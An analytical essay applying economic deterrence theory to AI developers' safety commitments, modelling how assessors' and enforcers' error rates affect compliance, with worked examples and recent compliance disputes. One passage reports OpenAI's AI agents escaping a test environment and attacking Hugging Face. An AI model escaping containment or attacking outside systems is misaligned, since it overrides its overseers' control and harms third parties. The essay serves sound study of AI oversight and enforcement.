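# How the accuracy of safety assessors and enforcers affects deterrence of AI developers

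## Commitments, assessors, enforcers and the errors they make

Deterrence is the effect of a possible penalty on a choice not yet made. Economists who study law enforcement have long asked how it depends on accuracy. People have little reason to obey a rule if those who break it are rarely punished, and even less if those who obey it are often punished too. Developers of advanced AI models now work under a similar arrangement. They promise safety measures, outsiders try to find out whether they carried them out, and a government, court or customer may punish a company that did not. The outsiders can miss a broken promise or accuse a company that kept its word, and either mistake changes what a company gains by keeping its promises. The general theory was developed for ordinary offenders and courts, so applying it to AI companies is an inference.

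Many of these promises are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will measure and limit severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Companies began to publish them voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. By May 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Most of these companies are frontier developers, meaning they build the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

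### One promise, from publication to penalty

A commitment is a safety measure, or a level of safety, that a developer has promised in its own framework, in an agreement or under a law. For example, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), OpenAI promises to run a suite of evaluations on each covered model before deploying it. A developer's achievement is what it then does, or the level of safety it reaches.

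If the engineers run the whole suite before releasing the model, the achievement matches the commitment. If a competitor is about to launch and they run only half the suite before release, leaving the rest for the following week, the achievement falls below the commitment. This is a shortfall, or violation, even if the model turns out to be harmless, because violations are defined by the commitment rather than by harm. A developer that keeps every promise may still release a model that does damage.

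An assessor is an independent body that compares what a company achieved with what it committed to, and reports whether there is a shortfall. Homewood and colleagues list what an assessor could examine, from public documents and organisation charts, through internal reports and staff interviews, to the company's monitoring systems and code. The depth of access matters a good deal when the company has promised to carry out tests. An assessor may learn from a published safety report that testing took place, but could learn from internal logs on which day it happened.

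The assessor only reports its findings. The enforcer is the body that decides whether to penalise the developer for a reported shortfall. It might fine the developer, seek a court order or cancel a contract. It might also take no action because it finds the evidence thin or has nobody free to pursue the case.

Deterrence acts at the start, when the managers decide whether to wait for the second half of the tests. Assessment can also raise compliance in other ways. Homewood and colleagues expect reviewers to spot lapses that a company had overlooked, and they note that employees may tell reviewers about problems they had not shared with upper management. If the company then fixes an honest oversight, its compliance improves, but not because of the threat of a penalty.

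In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that three models OpenAI had released since May, including the flagship GPT-6 Astra, came without the risk tiers described in OpenAI's own framework (ratings from one to three in each category of danger). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance with the Californian law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The company had published evaluations under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down.

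Who is right depends partly on facts that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI promises to estimate risks in tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Readers of its safety reports can check whether tiers appear in them, but not whether staff assigned tiers internally or decided that doing so was impracticable.

### Kept promises and good promises

An assessor can be right that a developer kept its promises even though the developer's models are still dangerous. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of review. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether the company does what its framework requires, such as running the promised tests before release. In an adequacy review, the outsider judges whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, is good enough to contain the risks, including whether those tests would have exposed a dangerous model.

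Adequacy is probably harder to judge, because the reviewer needs a standard other than the company's own text. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) was an early attempt to supply one. One reason for grading was that poor marks might push companies to improve. Another was that regulators might one day have to judge adequacy themselves and would need time to learn how.

The gap between the two reviews matters because developers write their own promises. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to satisfy it, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations, and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the thinner document because it designed the document to be easy to pass.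 Gallagher is part of the Midas Project, which campaigns on these questions. The piece also includes Dean Ball's contrary view that leaving the content of the promises open is arguably a strength of the law, given how fast the technology changes.

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would check a company's practices against its own stated policies, and also against regulations and industry best practice, which no single company writes for itself. But penalties for broken promises can only push a developer to do what it promised, so a developer that promised very little has little to fear from them, however accurate the assessor is.

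### Disputes over words and disputes over facts

Comparing achievement with commitment sounds mechanical, and in practice either side of the comparison can be in doubt.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, and a dispute followed over what its Preparedness Framework required. Under the framework, that rating called for special safeguards against a model that deceives its operators or sabotages their work. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also operate on its own over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only proxies, not a definitive test, for that kind of autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found no ambiguity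 in the documents. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In that case the parties could agree on everything OpenAI did and still disagree about whether there was a shortfall. The watchdog's report would be correct under one reading of the framework but would accuse a compliant company under the other. Nobody can count the episode as an error of either kind until somebody with authority settles what the framework means. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

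In Google's case, the difficulty was more in establishing the facts. Google has committed to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher reasonably infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, but outsiders could not check which model it used.

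Numerical limits remove only some of the vagueness in commitments. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. A small measurement error could put a score that close to the limit on the wrong side of it.

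### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

Suppose the developer in fact either kept the commitment or fell short of it. At the end of the process it either pays a penalty or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The enforcer imposes a penalty | The enforcer imposes no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer fell short** | Correct penalty | Missed violation: the assessor did not report the shortfall, or the enforcer let the report drop |
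| **The developer complied** | Wrongful penalty: the assessor reported a shortfall that did not exist, and the enforcer acted on the report | Correct result, even if the enforcer first had to reject a mistaken report |

The mistaken report in the bottom row is a wrongful finding. It can hurt a developer even without an official penalty, because it brings unjustified negative attention, as Homewood and colleagues observe. A customer who leaves after reading the report is in effect an enforcer who decided quickly.

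Sometimes the assessor reaches no verdict. Homewood and colleagues anticipate that reviewers may say they lack the information to determine compliance. A developer that fell short then benefits as much as it would if the assessor had missed the violation, unless the enforcer treats missing evidence as a shortfall.

"Missed violation" and "wrongful finding" are clearer than the usual technical names, which can each refer to either error. Homewood and colleagues call it a false positive when reviewers pass a company that did not comply, and a false negative when they fail one that did. This treats "positive" as good news for the company. In medicine, a positive result means that the test found the condition it was looking for, so by that usage a false positive would be a finding against a company that complied. "Type I error" is also ambiguous. Statisticians use it for rejecting a starting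 assumption that is in fact true, so its meaning depends on the assumption. It is a wrongful finding if one presumes that the developer complied, and a missed violation if one presumes a shortfall until the developer proves otherwise.

### The probabilities and the money

An assessor's catch rate, *a*, is the probability that it reports a shortfall when there is one. If 100 developers all skip their promised tests and the assessor reports 80 of them, *a* is 0.8. Its false-alarm rate, *b*, is the probability that it reports a shortfall when there is none. If another 100 developers all run their tests and the assessor wrongly reports 10 of them, *b* is 0.1.

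The enforcer has rates of its own. If it penalises 40 of the 80 developers in the correct reports, then *c*, the probability that it penalises a correct report, is 0.5. If it penalises 2 of the 10 in the mistaken reports, then *d*, the probability that it penalises a mistaken one, is 0.2. A developer pays only if both bodies act, so the probabilities multiply:

- after a shortfall, the probability of a penalty is *pV* = *ac* = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40;
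- after compliance, it is *pC* = *bd* = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

The difference in penalty risk, *pV* − *pC*, is how much the probability of a penalty rises when the developer breaks its promise. Here it is 0.38.

These invented figures show how a careful enforcer can protect compliant developers and still leave developers with less reason to comply. If the enforcer had penalised everyone the assessor reported, violators would have faced an 80% risk of penalty and compliant developers a 10% risk, a ratio of eight to one. After the enforcer sifts the reports, the risks are 40% and 2%, a ratio of twenty to one, but the difference in risk has shrunk from 0.70 to 0.38.

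A high catch rate means little on its own. An assessor that reported every developer it looked at would have a catch rate of *a* = 1 but also a false-report rate of *b* = 1. Unless the enforcer could tell good reports from bad, violators and compliant developers would then face the same risk of penalty. The assessor and the enforcer each choose an evidence threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the assessor declares a shortfall or the enforcer penalises one. For given evidence, a higher threshold lowers the rate of wrongful findings or penalties but raises the rate of missed violations.

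The last two variables are amounts of money. *F* is what a penalty costs the developer, including any lost business as well as a fine. *g* is what the developer saves or earns by not keeping the commitment, in the same units. For a testing promise, *g* includes the staff time and computing saved by skipping the tests, but avoiding the delay may well be worth more. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, has described the pressure that a large *g* creates inside a company. He said the framework created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher explains that finding those capabilities could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

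### Who assesses and who enforces

Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test frontier models, and Homewood and colleagues consider them as possible compliance reviewers alongside accounting firms, security auditors and law firms. California has begun setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and registering evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Enforcers include state attorneys general, courts and the European Commission. The Commission is the sole enforcer of the EU's rules for AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Customers, investors and insurers can also punish a developer by taking their money elsewhere or charging more.

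The roles of assessor and enforcer can overlap. The formula *pV* = *ac* assumes that the enforcer waits for an assessor's report, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have to. His department monitors AI companies' compliance with state law and gathers evidence itself. In September 2026 it served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The investigation concerned an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

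In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, alleging, among other things, that the company failed to comply with its own internal policies (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). His office says OpenAI has not answered the detailed questions the office asked about such incidents (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

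A court must decide on these allegations. In a case like this, *pV* is best read as the total probability that a developer that fell short ends up paying, by whatever route, and *pC* as the same probability for one that complied. Enforcement also has two steps, since the attorney general must bring the case and the court must agree with him. If he brought cases for half of all real shortfalls and won 60% of those cases, only 30% of the shortfalls would end in a penalty, even if his investigators had found every one.

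## How errors change a developer's decision to comply

Economists usually treat breaking a rule as a choice like any other. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everybody else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

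Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*), where *Y* is what the offence brings in, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, *p* is the probability of conviction, and *U* is how much the offender values a given sum. This simplifies to *Y* − *pf* for risk-neutral people, who care only about the average result and so treat a 10% chance of losing $1,000 the same as a sure loss of $100.

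By inference, the threat of a penalty deters an AI developer from falling short if *pV* × *F* is greater than *g*, where *pV* is the probability that a shortfall is penalized, *F* is what the penalty costs the developer, and *g* is the gain from falling short. If the gain is 100 and half of all shortfalls are penalized, the penalty must cost the developer more than 200.

A risk-neutral offender responds only to the expected penalty, which is the probability of being punished multiplied by the size of the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, compare a $4,000 fine that offenders pay a quarter of the time with a $10,000 fine that they pay a tenth of the time. The expected fine is $1,000 in both cases, so the two deter equally, but the second is cheaper to enforce because the authorities need to catch fewer people.

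In Becker's model, only offenders are penalized, so the model leaves out the risk that people who obey the law will be penalized by mistake.

### Adding wrongful penalties

Rizzolli and Stanca (2009), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, credit Harris (1970) with adding wrongful convictions to Becker's model, and Png (1986) with modelling the effect of both errors together. The change is small on paper. A developer that complies gives up *g* and still faces a penalty with probability *pC*, so on average it loses *pC* × *F*. A developer that falls short gains *g* and on average loses *pV* × *F*. Complying is the better choice if

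−*pC* × *F* > *g* − *pV* × *F*,

and moving the penalties to the same side gives

(*pV* − *pC*) × *F* > *g*.

The penalty must therefore be larger than *g* divided by the difference in penalty risk. Only the risk added by a shortfall affects the decision, because the developer bears the rest whatever it does. A company that faces an 80% chance of a penalty if it breaks its promise and a 70% chance if it keeps it has the same incentive to comply as one that faces chances of 10% and zero. If the gain *g* is 100, both would need a penalty above 1,000.

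Polinsky and Shavell write the same condition in a different form, in which a person offends if *g* is greater than (1 − *ε*1 − *ε*2)*pf*. Here *p* is the probability that the authorities detect the person, and *ε*1 and *ε*2 are the probabilities of the two errors after detection. Rizzolli and Stanca number the errors the other way round, which makes no difference because the formula uses only the sum of the two probabilities.

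A one-point rise in the rate of wrongful penalties weakens deterrence as much as a one-point rise in the rate of missed violations, because both narrow the gap between a violator's risk of penalty and a compliant developer's. Suppose that violators face a 72% risk and compliant developers a 3% risk. The difference is 69 percentage points, so if a developer gains 100 by breaking its promise, the penalty must exceed about 145 to deter it. If one more violator in every hundred escapes, or one more compliant developer in every hundred is penalized, the difference falls to 68 points and the penalty must exceed about 147.

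Reducing either error by one percentage point has the same effect on deterrence, but reducing each by the same proportion can have very different effects. In the example, 28 of every 100 violators escape, while only 3 of every 100 compliant developers are penalized. Halving the missed violations would widen the gap between the two groups' chances of being penalized by 14 percentage points, while halving the wrongful penalties would widen it by only 1.5. Treating the two errors as equal also assumes that the developer is risk-neutral. Rizzolli and Stanca show that wrongful penalties weaken deterrence more than missed violations do for someone who dislikes risk.

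A developer's decision depends on what it believes the probabilities are. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Ehrlich's (1982) observation that convicting an innocent person can increase deterrence if other would-be offenders think the person was guilty. The same could happen among AI companies, although this is an inference. When a rival pays a fine, the rival knows whether it had kept its promises, but other developers often cannot tell. A developer that assumes the fine was deserved will raise its estimate of *pV* but not of *pC*.

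### Two stages and four rates

If the enforcer acts only on the assessor's reports, so that *pV* = *ac* and *pC* = *bd*, the deterrence condition becomes

(*ac* − *bd*) × *F* > *g*.

This holds even if the enforcer relies heavily on the assessor's evidence instead of judging independently, because *c* and *d* describe what the enforcer does once it has the report.

This example uses the same assessor as the earlier one, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, and a stricter enforcer that penalises 90% of correct reports and 30% of mistaken ones. These and the other figures in the table are invented. The gain from falling short is 100 throughout.

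| | Risk after a shortfall (*pV*) | Risk after compliance (*pC*) | Difference | Penalty must exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.1, *c* = 0.9, *d* = 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 145 |
| Enforcer penalises every report: *c* = *d* = 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 143 |
| Assessor catches half as many: *a* = 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 303 |
| Enforcer rarely acts: *c* = 0.3, *d* = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 435 |

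An enforcer that penalises every report deters slightly better than the careful one in the starting case. Checking the reports spares 8 of every 100 violators and 7 of every 100 compliant developers from a penalty. This narrows the gap between the two groups' risk of a penalty by only one percentage point, and raising the penalty from 143 to 145 makes up for it. Checking also reduces the share of compliant developers who are penalised from 10% to 3%, which prevents many undeserved penalties if most developers comply. Among 90 compliant developers and 10 violators, the enforcer that penalises every report would impose about 8 deserved penalties and 9 undeserved ones, while the careful one would impose about 7 deserved penalties and fewer than 3 undeserved ones.

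Checking reports can also strengthen deterrence if, per hundred developers of each kind, the enforcer spares more compliant developers than it releases violators. Careful checking therefore helps more when the assessor wrongly reports more compliant developers. If the assessor wrongly reported 20% of compliant developers instead of 10%, the careful enforcer would spare 14 compliant developers per hundred and still release only 8 violators. The difference in risk would then be 66 points with checking and 60 without.

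The formula has to change if the enforcer also looks for shortfalls itself, as California's attorney general does. Suppose the assessor catches only 40% of shortfalls, but the enforcer's own investigators find and penalise a quarter of those the assessor missed. The risk of a penalty after a shortfall rises from 0.36 to 0.51. If these investigators never penalise a compliant developer, the penalty needs to exceed only about 208 instead of 303.

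### Which rate to improve

Because *a* and *c* are multiplied together, the effect of raising one is proportional to the current level of the other. In the starting case, raising the assessor's catch rate *a* by one percentage point widens the difference in risk by 0.9 points, because the enforcer penalises 90% of the additional correct reports. Raising the enforcer's rate *c* by one point widens it by 0.8 points.

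The same reasoning applies to mistakes against compliant developers, but the effect is smaller. Lowering the assessor's false-alarm rate by a point widens the difference by only 0.3 of a point, because the enforcer would have rejected most of those reports. The two errors therefore matter equally in final penalties but not in the assessor's reports, where an additional missed violation weakens deterrence three times as much as an additional wrongful finding. This assumes that a finding does no harm until the enforcer acts on it. If customers leave as soon as they read the report, some of the penalty occurs without the enforcer's review, and wrongful findings weaken deterrence more.

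When one stage is much weaker than the other, improving the weaker stage lowers the necessary penalty more. In the last row of the table, the assessor catches 80% of shortfalls and the enforcer penalises only 30% of correct reports. Raising the assessor's catch rate by ten percentage points would lower the necessary penalty from 435 to about 385, while raising the enforcer's rate by the same amount would lower it to about 323.

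If this enforcer did not change, the necessary penalty would be about 333 even with an assessor that reported every shortfall and made no wrongful findings. That is still more than twice the figure in the starting case.

If the same arithmetic applies to AI companies, which is an inference, better evaluators will deter few broken promises as long as the bodies that receive their reports seldom act. However, the arithmetic compares equal percentage-point gains in catch rate and enforcement, which are not equally hard to achieve. Raising the catch rate by ten points might only require access to a developer's test logs, while raising the enforcement rate by ten points might require a new law.

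### When a larger fine does not help

The necessary penalty grows quickly as the difference in risk shrinks. If the gain is 100, the penalty must exceed 1,000 when the difference is 10 percentage points, and 10,000 when it is 1 point. If the difference is zero, no penalty is large enough. That would happen if an assessor reported one developer in five at random and the enforcer fined every developer reported. A larger fine would then make developers poorer without giving them any reason to keep their promises.

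Deterrence disappears in this way only if neither the assessor nor the enforcer distinguishes violators from compliant developers. If the assessor's reports are random but the enforcer penalises 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the mistaken ones, the risk of a penalty is 18% for a violator and 6% for a compliant developer. The threat of a penalty can still deter violations, but the penalty would have to exceed about 833.

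A developer that complies could even be more likely to be fined than one that falls short, in which case a larger fine would encourage shortfalls. Economists normally assume this doesn't happen, which is reasonable because courts surely convict the guilty more often than the innocent. But it is conceivable with safety tests. A developer that runs every test it promised will have records of alarming results, which an assessor might misread as evidence of a violation, while a developer that quietly skipped the tests will have no such records.

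The size of a penalty is also limited. Polinsky and Shavell suggest treating a person's wealth as the maximum fine, and a legal cap may be much lower. With a gain of 100 and a cap of 200, the difference in risk must be more than 50 percentage points. Only the first two rows of the table meet this condition.

### When accuracy is worth its cost

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, examine why reducing error benefits society and how error affects the best probability and size of penalties. Drawing on this work, Polinsky and Shavell explain that mistakes weaken deterrence, whether a compliant party is penalized or a violator is not. Authorities then need to detect more offenders or impose larger penalties to get the same effect. Because reducing either kind of mistake increases deterrence, it may be worth spending money to do so.

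Suppose the penalty is 200 and the four rates are those of the starting case. The threat of the penalty then deters every developer whose gain from falling short is below 138. An assessor with better access might catch 90% of shortfalls instead of 80%, which would raise that threshold to 156.

The additional deterrence comes entirely from developers whose gains lie between 138 and 156. If no developer falls in that range, the better assessor deters no additional developers. Deterring even one may be very valuable, though, if that developer's shortfall could contribute to a catastrophe.

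Raising the penalty to about 226 would deter the same developers without any additional investigation. Economists often treat fines as costless to society because they only transfer money, and on that view a higher fine looks clearly better than more investigation. The case for accuracy is therefore strongest when penalties cannot go higher, or when higher penalties would themselves do harm.

One such harm falls on developers that comply. If the catch rate drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and a larger penalty makes up for it, a compliant developer's average loss from wrongful penalties rises from about 4 to about 9, because the penalty doubles while the chance of being wrongly penalized stays at 3%. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken liability can also discourage people from taking up a worthwhile activity at all, apart from its effect on whether they obey the rules.

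Inspecting fewer developers affects deterrence differently from inspecting them less accurately. Suppose the assessor inspects a random half of developers, as accurately as before. Violators and compliant developers are then both half as likely as before to be penalized, and a penalty of about 290 restores deterrence. A compliant developer's average loss remains about 4, because the penalty is twice as large but imposed half as often. This is why Polinsky and Shavell find that mistakes do not overturn the usual argument for high fines and infrequent detection, provided that people are risk-neutral. The argument does not justify tolerating an assessor that inspects every developer but misses most violations.

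### Mistakes about who did it

Some researchers dispute that a wrongful penalty weakens deterrence as much as a missed violation. Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, argue that mistakes about an offender's identity do not in themselves lower deterrence. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, first distinguished these from mistakes about the act, using speeding as an example. Police make a mistake about the act when they measure a car's speed wrongly, and a mistake about identity when they misread the number plate in a photograph and fine the wrong driver.

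A driver who slows down is less likely to be fined for his own driving, but he can still be fined by mistake for someone else's. The risk of a mistaken fine is the same whether or not he speeds, so it doesn't affect his decision.

The same thing happens in the deterrence condition. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of paying a penalty for something another developer did. Adding this to the starting case raises the expected number of penalties to 0.77 after a shortfall and 0.08 after compliance. The difference is still 0.69, so the necessary penalty is still about 145. Lando is right on this point, and the traditional formula gives the wrong penalty if one includes every kind of wrongful penalty in *pC* without adding the same risk to *pV*.

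The cancellation requires that the two penalties add together. If a developer can suffer the penalty only once, as when it loses a particular government contract, it loses nothing more by breaking its own promise after somebody else's fault has already lost it the contract. The effect is modest, with the difference in risk falling to about 0.66 and the penalty having to exceed about 153.

Lando also considers several indirect effects, including that investigators who have convicted the wrong person may stop looking for the right one. He calculates that even if one offence in ten ended in a wrongful conviction, and avoiding it would lead to the real offender 30% of the time, eliminating these mistakes would raise the risk of punishment by only about three percentage points.

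Somebody who passes up a chance to commit a crime may also be blamed when another person takes it. Lando gives an example with ten other possible suspects, a 50% chance that somebody else commits the crime and a 10% chance that the police convict the wrong person, which makes the risk to any one suspect 0.5%. He concludes that such effects can go in either direction and are usually small, largely because many people share the risk. Rizzolli and Stanca cite a critique of his argument by Garoupa and Rizzolli.

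Frontier developers can probably take less reassurance from the risk being shared among many people, since there are only about a dozen of them. With three possible suspects instead of ten, the risk in Lando's example would be about 1.7%. That is still small, but investigators who struggle to trace an AI system to its developer might well be wrong more than 10% of the time.

### Which kind of mistake happens with AI developers

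Investigators can make a mistake of identity when the damage is obvious but nobody is sure whose system caused it. If AI agents break into a company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, investigators could attribute the attack to the wrong developer. They could also blame one company's model for malicious code that a criminal wrote with another's. Lando does not discuss AI companies, so applying his distinction to them is an inference.

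Violators may be more likely than compliant developers to be blamed for somebody else's attack. Suppose a developer has promised to keep complete logs of what its agents do. If it keeps the promise, it can show investigators that its agents were doing something else at the time of the attack. If it doesn't, it may be unable to clear itself. If the risk of being wrongly blamed were 5% without logs and 1% with them, keeping the logs would lower that risk by 4 percentage points, which would give the developer another reason to keep its promise.

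Disputes over safety frameworks mostly concern conduct rather than identity. Nobody doubts that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex or that Google released Deep Think. The disputes are about whether OpenAI's framework required special safeguards and which model Deep Think ran on. The second question matters because the answer determines whether Google owed new evaluations.

An assessor that wrongly found a shortfall in cases like these would be mistaken about what the developer had done. Keeping its promise would have protected the developer less than it expected, so the traditional argument would apply. The objection therefore corrects the general theory but gives little reason to excuse wrongful findings in compliance reviews.

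Lando and Mungan also argue that if a court takes up cases only after harm has occurred, it has fewer chances to wrongly convict people who behaved lawfully, because lawful behaviour causes harm less often.

Suppose that a serious incident follows 10% of violations but only 2% of cases where the developer complies. Investigators then catch 80% of the violators and wrongly accuse 10% of the compliant developers. If every accusation leads to a penalty, a violator has an 8% risk of being penalized and a compliant developer has a 0.2% risk. A one-point rise in the rate of missed violations now weakens deterrence five times as much as a one-point rise in the rate of wrongful findings. But the penalty has to exceed about 1,280, since most violators never face an investigation. An assessor that reviews developers before anything goes wrong can deter with much smaller penalties, but its wrongful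 findings weaken deterrence more.

### Commitments that a developer can exceed

The equal weight of the two errors also depends on the developer having only two options. A driver can choose any speed, and Lando points out that one who fears a faulty speed camera may drive well below the limit. The risk of wrongful penalties then increases compliance, possibly too much. He attributes the original analysis to Shavell and to Craswell and Calfee, who found that overcompliance is likely unless the uncertainty is too large.

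Some AI commitments set a numerical limit rather than make a yes-or-no promise. For example, xAI set a 50% limit on lying in an honesty test. Suppose the assessor's measurement can be off by up to 5 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A model that truly lies 49% of the time then has a 40% chance of failing, while one that lies 45% of the time has no chance of failing. If a failure costs the developer 145, lowering the rate from 49% to 45% saves it 58 on average. The developer may well make this improvement even though its commitment doesn't require it.

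If the measurement can instead be wrong by up to 50 points, the same improvement lowers the chance of failing only from 49% to 45%, and saves about 6. A developer that lets the rate rise to 55% faces a 55% chance of failing, which is hardly worse than staying within the limit. Moderate errors can therefore push developers to do more than they promised, but very large errors give them little reason to do even what they promised.

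## Trading missed violations against wrongful penalties

The examples so far changed one error rate and held the other fixed. An assessor can sometimes do this by getting better access to a developer's records. If it has to judge from the records it already has, it can only change how much evidence it requires to find a violation, which lowers one error rate but raises the other.

### Where to set the threshold

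Suppose an assessor summarises its evidence about each developer in a single suspicion score. Compliant developers score 0 on average and violators score 2. The evidence is noisy, so each group's scores form a bell curve around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and about two-thirds of the group score within one point of that average. The assessor reports every developer who scores above a threshold. For simplicity, assume the enforcer penalises everyone the assessor reports.

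| The assessor reports scores above | Violators penalised (*pV*) | Compliant developers penalised (*pC*) | Difference | Penalty must exceed about | Average cost to a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 0.625 | 1.60*g* | 0.49*g* |
| 1 (halfway) | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.683 | 1.46*g* | 0.23*g* |
| 1.64 | 63.9% | 5% | 0.589 | 1.70*g* | 0.085*g* |
| 2.33 | 37.2% | 1% | 0.362 | 2.76*g* | 0.028*g* |

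The last column multiplies the chance of a wrongful penalty by the smallest penalty that deters.

The halfway threshold deters best because a score of exactly 1 is equally common in both groups. Lower scores come more often from compliant developers, so an assessor that drops its threshold below 1 adds more wrongful findings than correct ones. It then needs a larger penalty to deter violations, and compliant developers lose more to wrongful penalties, so the first row is a bad choice by either measure. Raising the threshold above 1 reduces wrongful findings but misses more violators. For example, an assessor that reports 5% of compliant developers catches 63.9% of violators, while one that reports 6% catches 67.2%.

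*Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error* (Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana, 2020) derives the general rule for cases where a more suspicious score is always stronger evidence of guilt. Deterrence is greatest at the threshold where lowering it slightly would raise the probability of penalizing the innocent by as much as the probability of penalizing the guilty.

The smallest penalty that deters violations depends on the difference between violators' risk of being penalized (*pV*) and compliant developers' risk (*pC*). At that penalty, the average burden on compliant developers is *g* divided by (*pV*/*pC* − 1), so it falls as the ratio of the two risks rises. Violators are about 5 times as likely as compliant developers to pay at the halfway threshold and 37 times as likely at the strictest one. Switching from the first to the second raises the required penalty from 1.46*g* to 2.76*g*, but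 it cuts the average burden on compliant developers to about an eighth and deters violators just as much. An enforcer that can set any penalty should therefore require strong evidence.

Few enforcers have that freedom. If the law caps the penalty at 1.6*g*, the strictest threshold that still deters catches about 69% of violators and wrongly penalises about 7% of compliant developers. The average burden on compliant developers is then about 0.11*g*, nearly four times what it would be under the strictest threshold overall, with its much larger penalty. A cap that legislators meant as protection can therefore leave compliant developers worse off if the enforcer loosens its threshold to maintain deterrence. If the cap is below 1.46*g*, no threshold deters violations with this evidence.

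### Ten guilty for one innocent

Most legal systems are stricter than the halfway threshold. *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer* (Rizzolli and Saraceno, 2009) starts from William Blackstone's 1766 maxim, in which X is ten. Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred and Maimonides a thousand. Standard deterrence theory supports none of these ratios, because it treats missed violations and wrongful penalties as equally harmful.

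Rizzolli and Saraceno define X as the probability of acquitting a guilty person divided by the probability of convicting an innocent one. X is 1 at the halfway threshold, about 7 at the 5% threshold and about 63 at the 1% threshold. Blackstone's ratio of ten corresponds to catching about 60% of violators and wrongly penalising about 4% of compliant developers.

They defend a high X on grounds of cost. Every conviction costs the person convicted and the public, so a wrongful conviction wastes money as well as weakening deterrence. A wrongful acquittal also weakens deterrence but saves the cost of punishment. They conclude that keeping wrongful convictions to the minimum is always efficient, while tolerating more than the minimum of missed offences may be worthwhile.

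Near the halfway threshold, this caution barely raises the penalty needed for deterrence. If the assessor in the example raised its threshold from 1 to 1.1, the share of compliant developers wrongly penalized would fall from 15.9% to 13.6%, and the necessary penalty would rise by less than half a percent. Mungan and colleagues conclude more generally that whenever punishment has a net social cost, the best threshold is higher than the one that deters most. The two thresholds coincide only if penalties transfer money without any loss.

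An enforcer could also use more than one threshold. Teichman (2018) argues that criminal law does this routinely, by creating special offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter sentences, so that punishment is more severe when guilt is more certain. Suppose the enforcer imposes half the penalty for scores between 1 and 2.33 and the full penalty above that. The full penalty must exceed about 1.91*g*, and compliant developers bear an average penalty of 0.16*g*. With a single threshold and the same maximum penalty, they would bear only 0.06*g*.

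Grading penalties by the strength of the evidence works poorly here because half-penalties are imposed when the evidence is weaker, and a larger share of the developers penalized in those cases are innocent. But grading makes the typical mistake smaller, which may matter more to a company that a full penalty would ruin.

### Why most findings can be wrong

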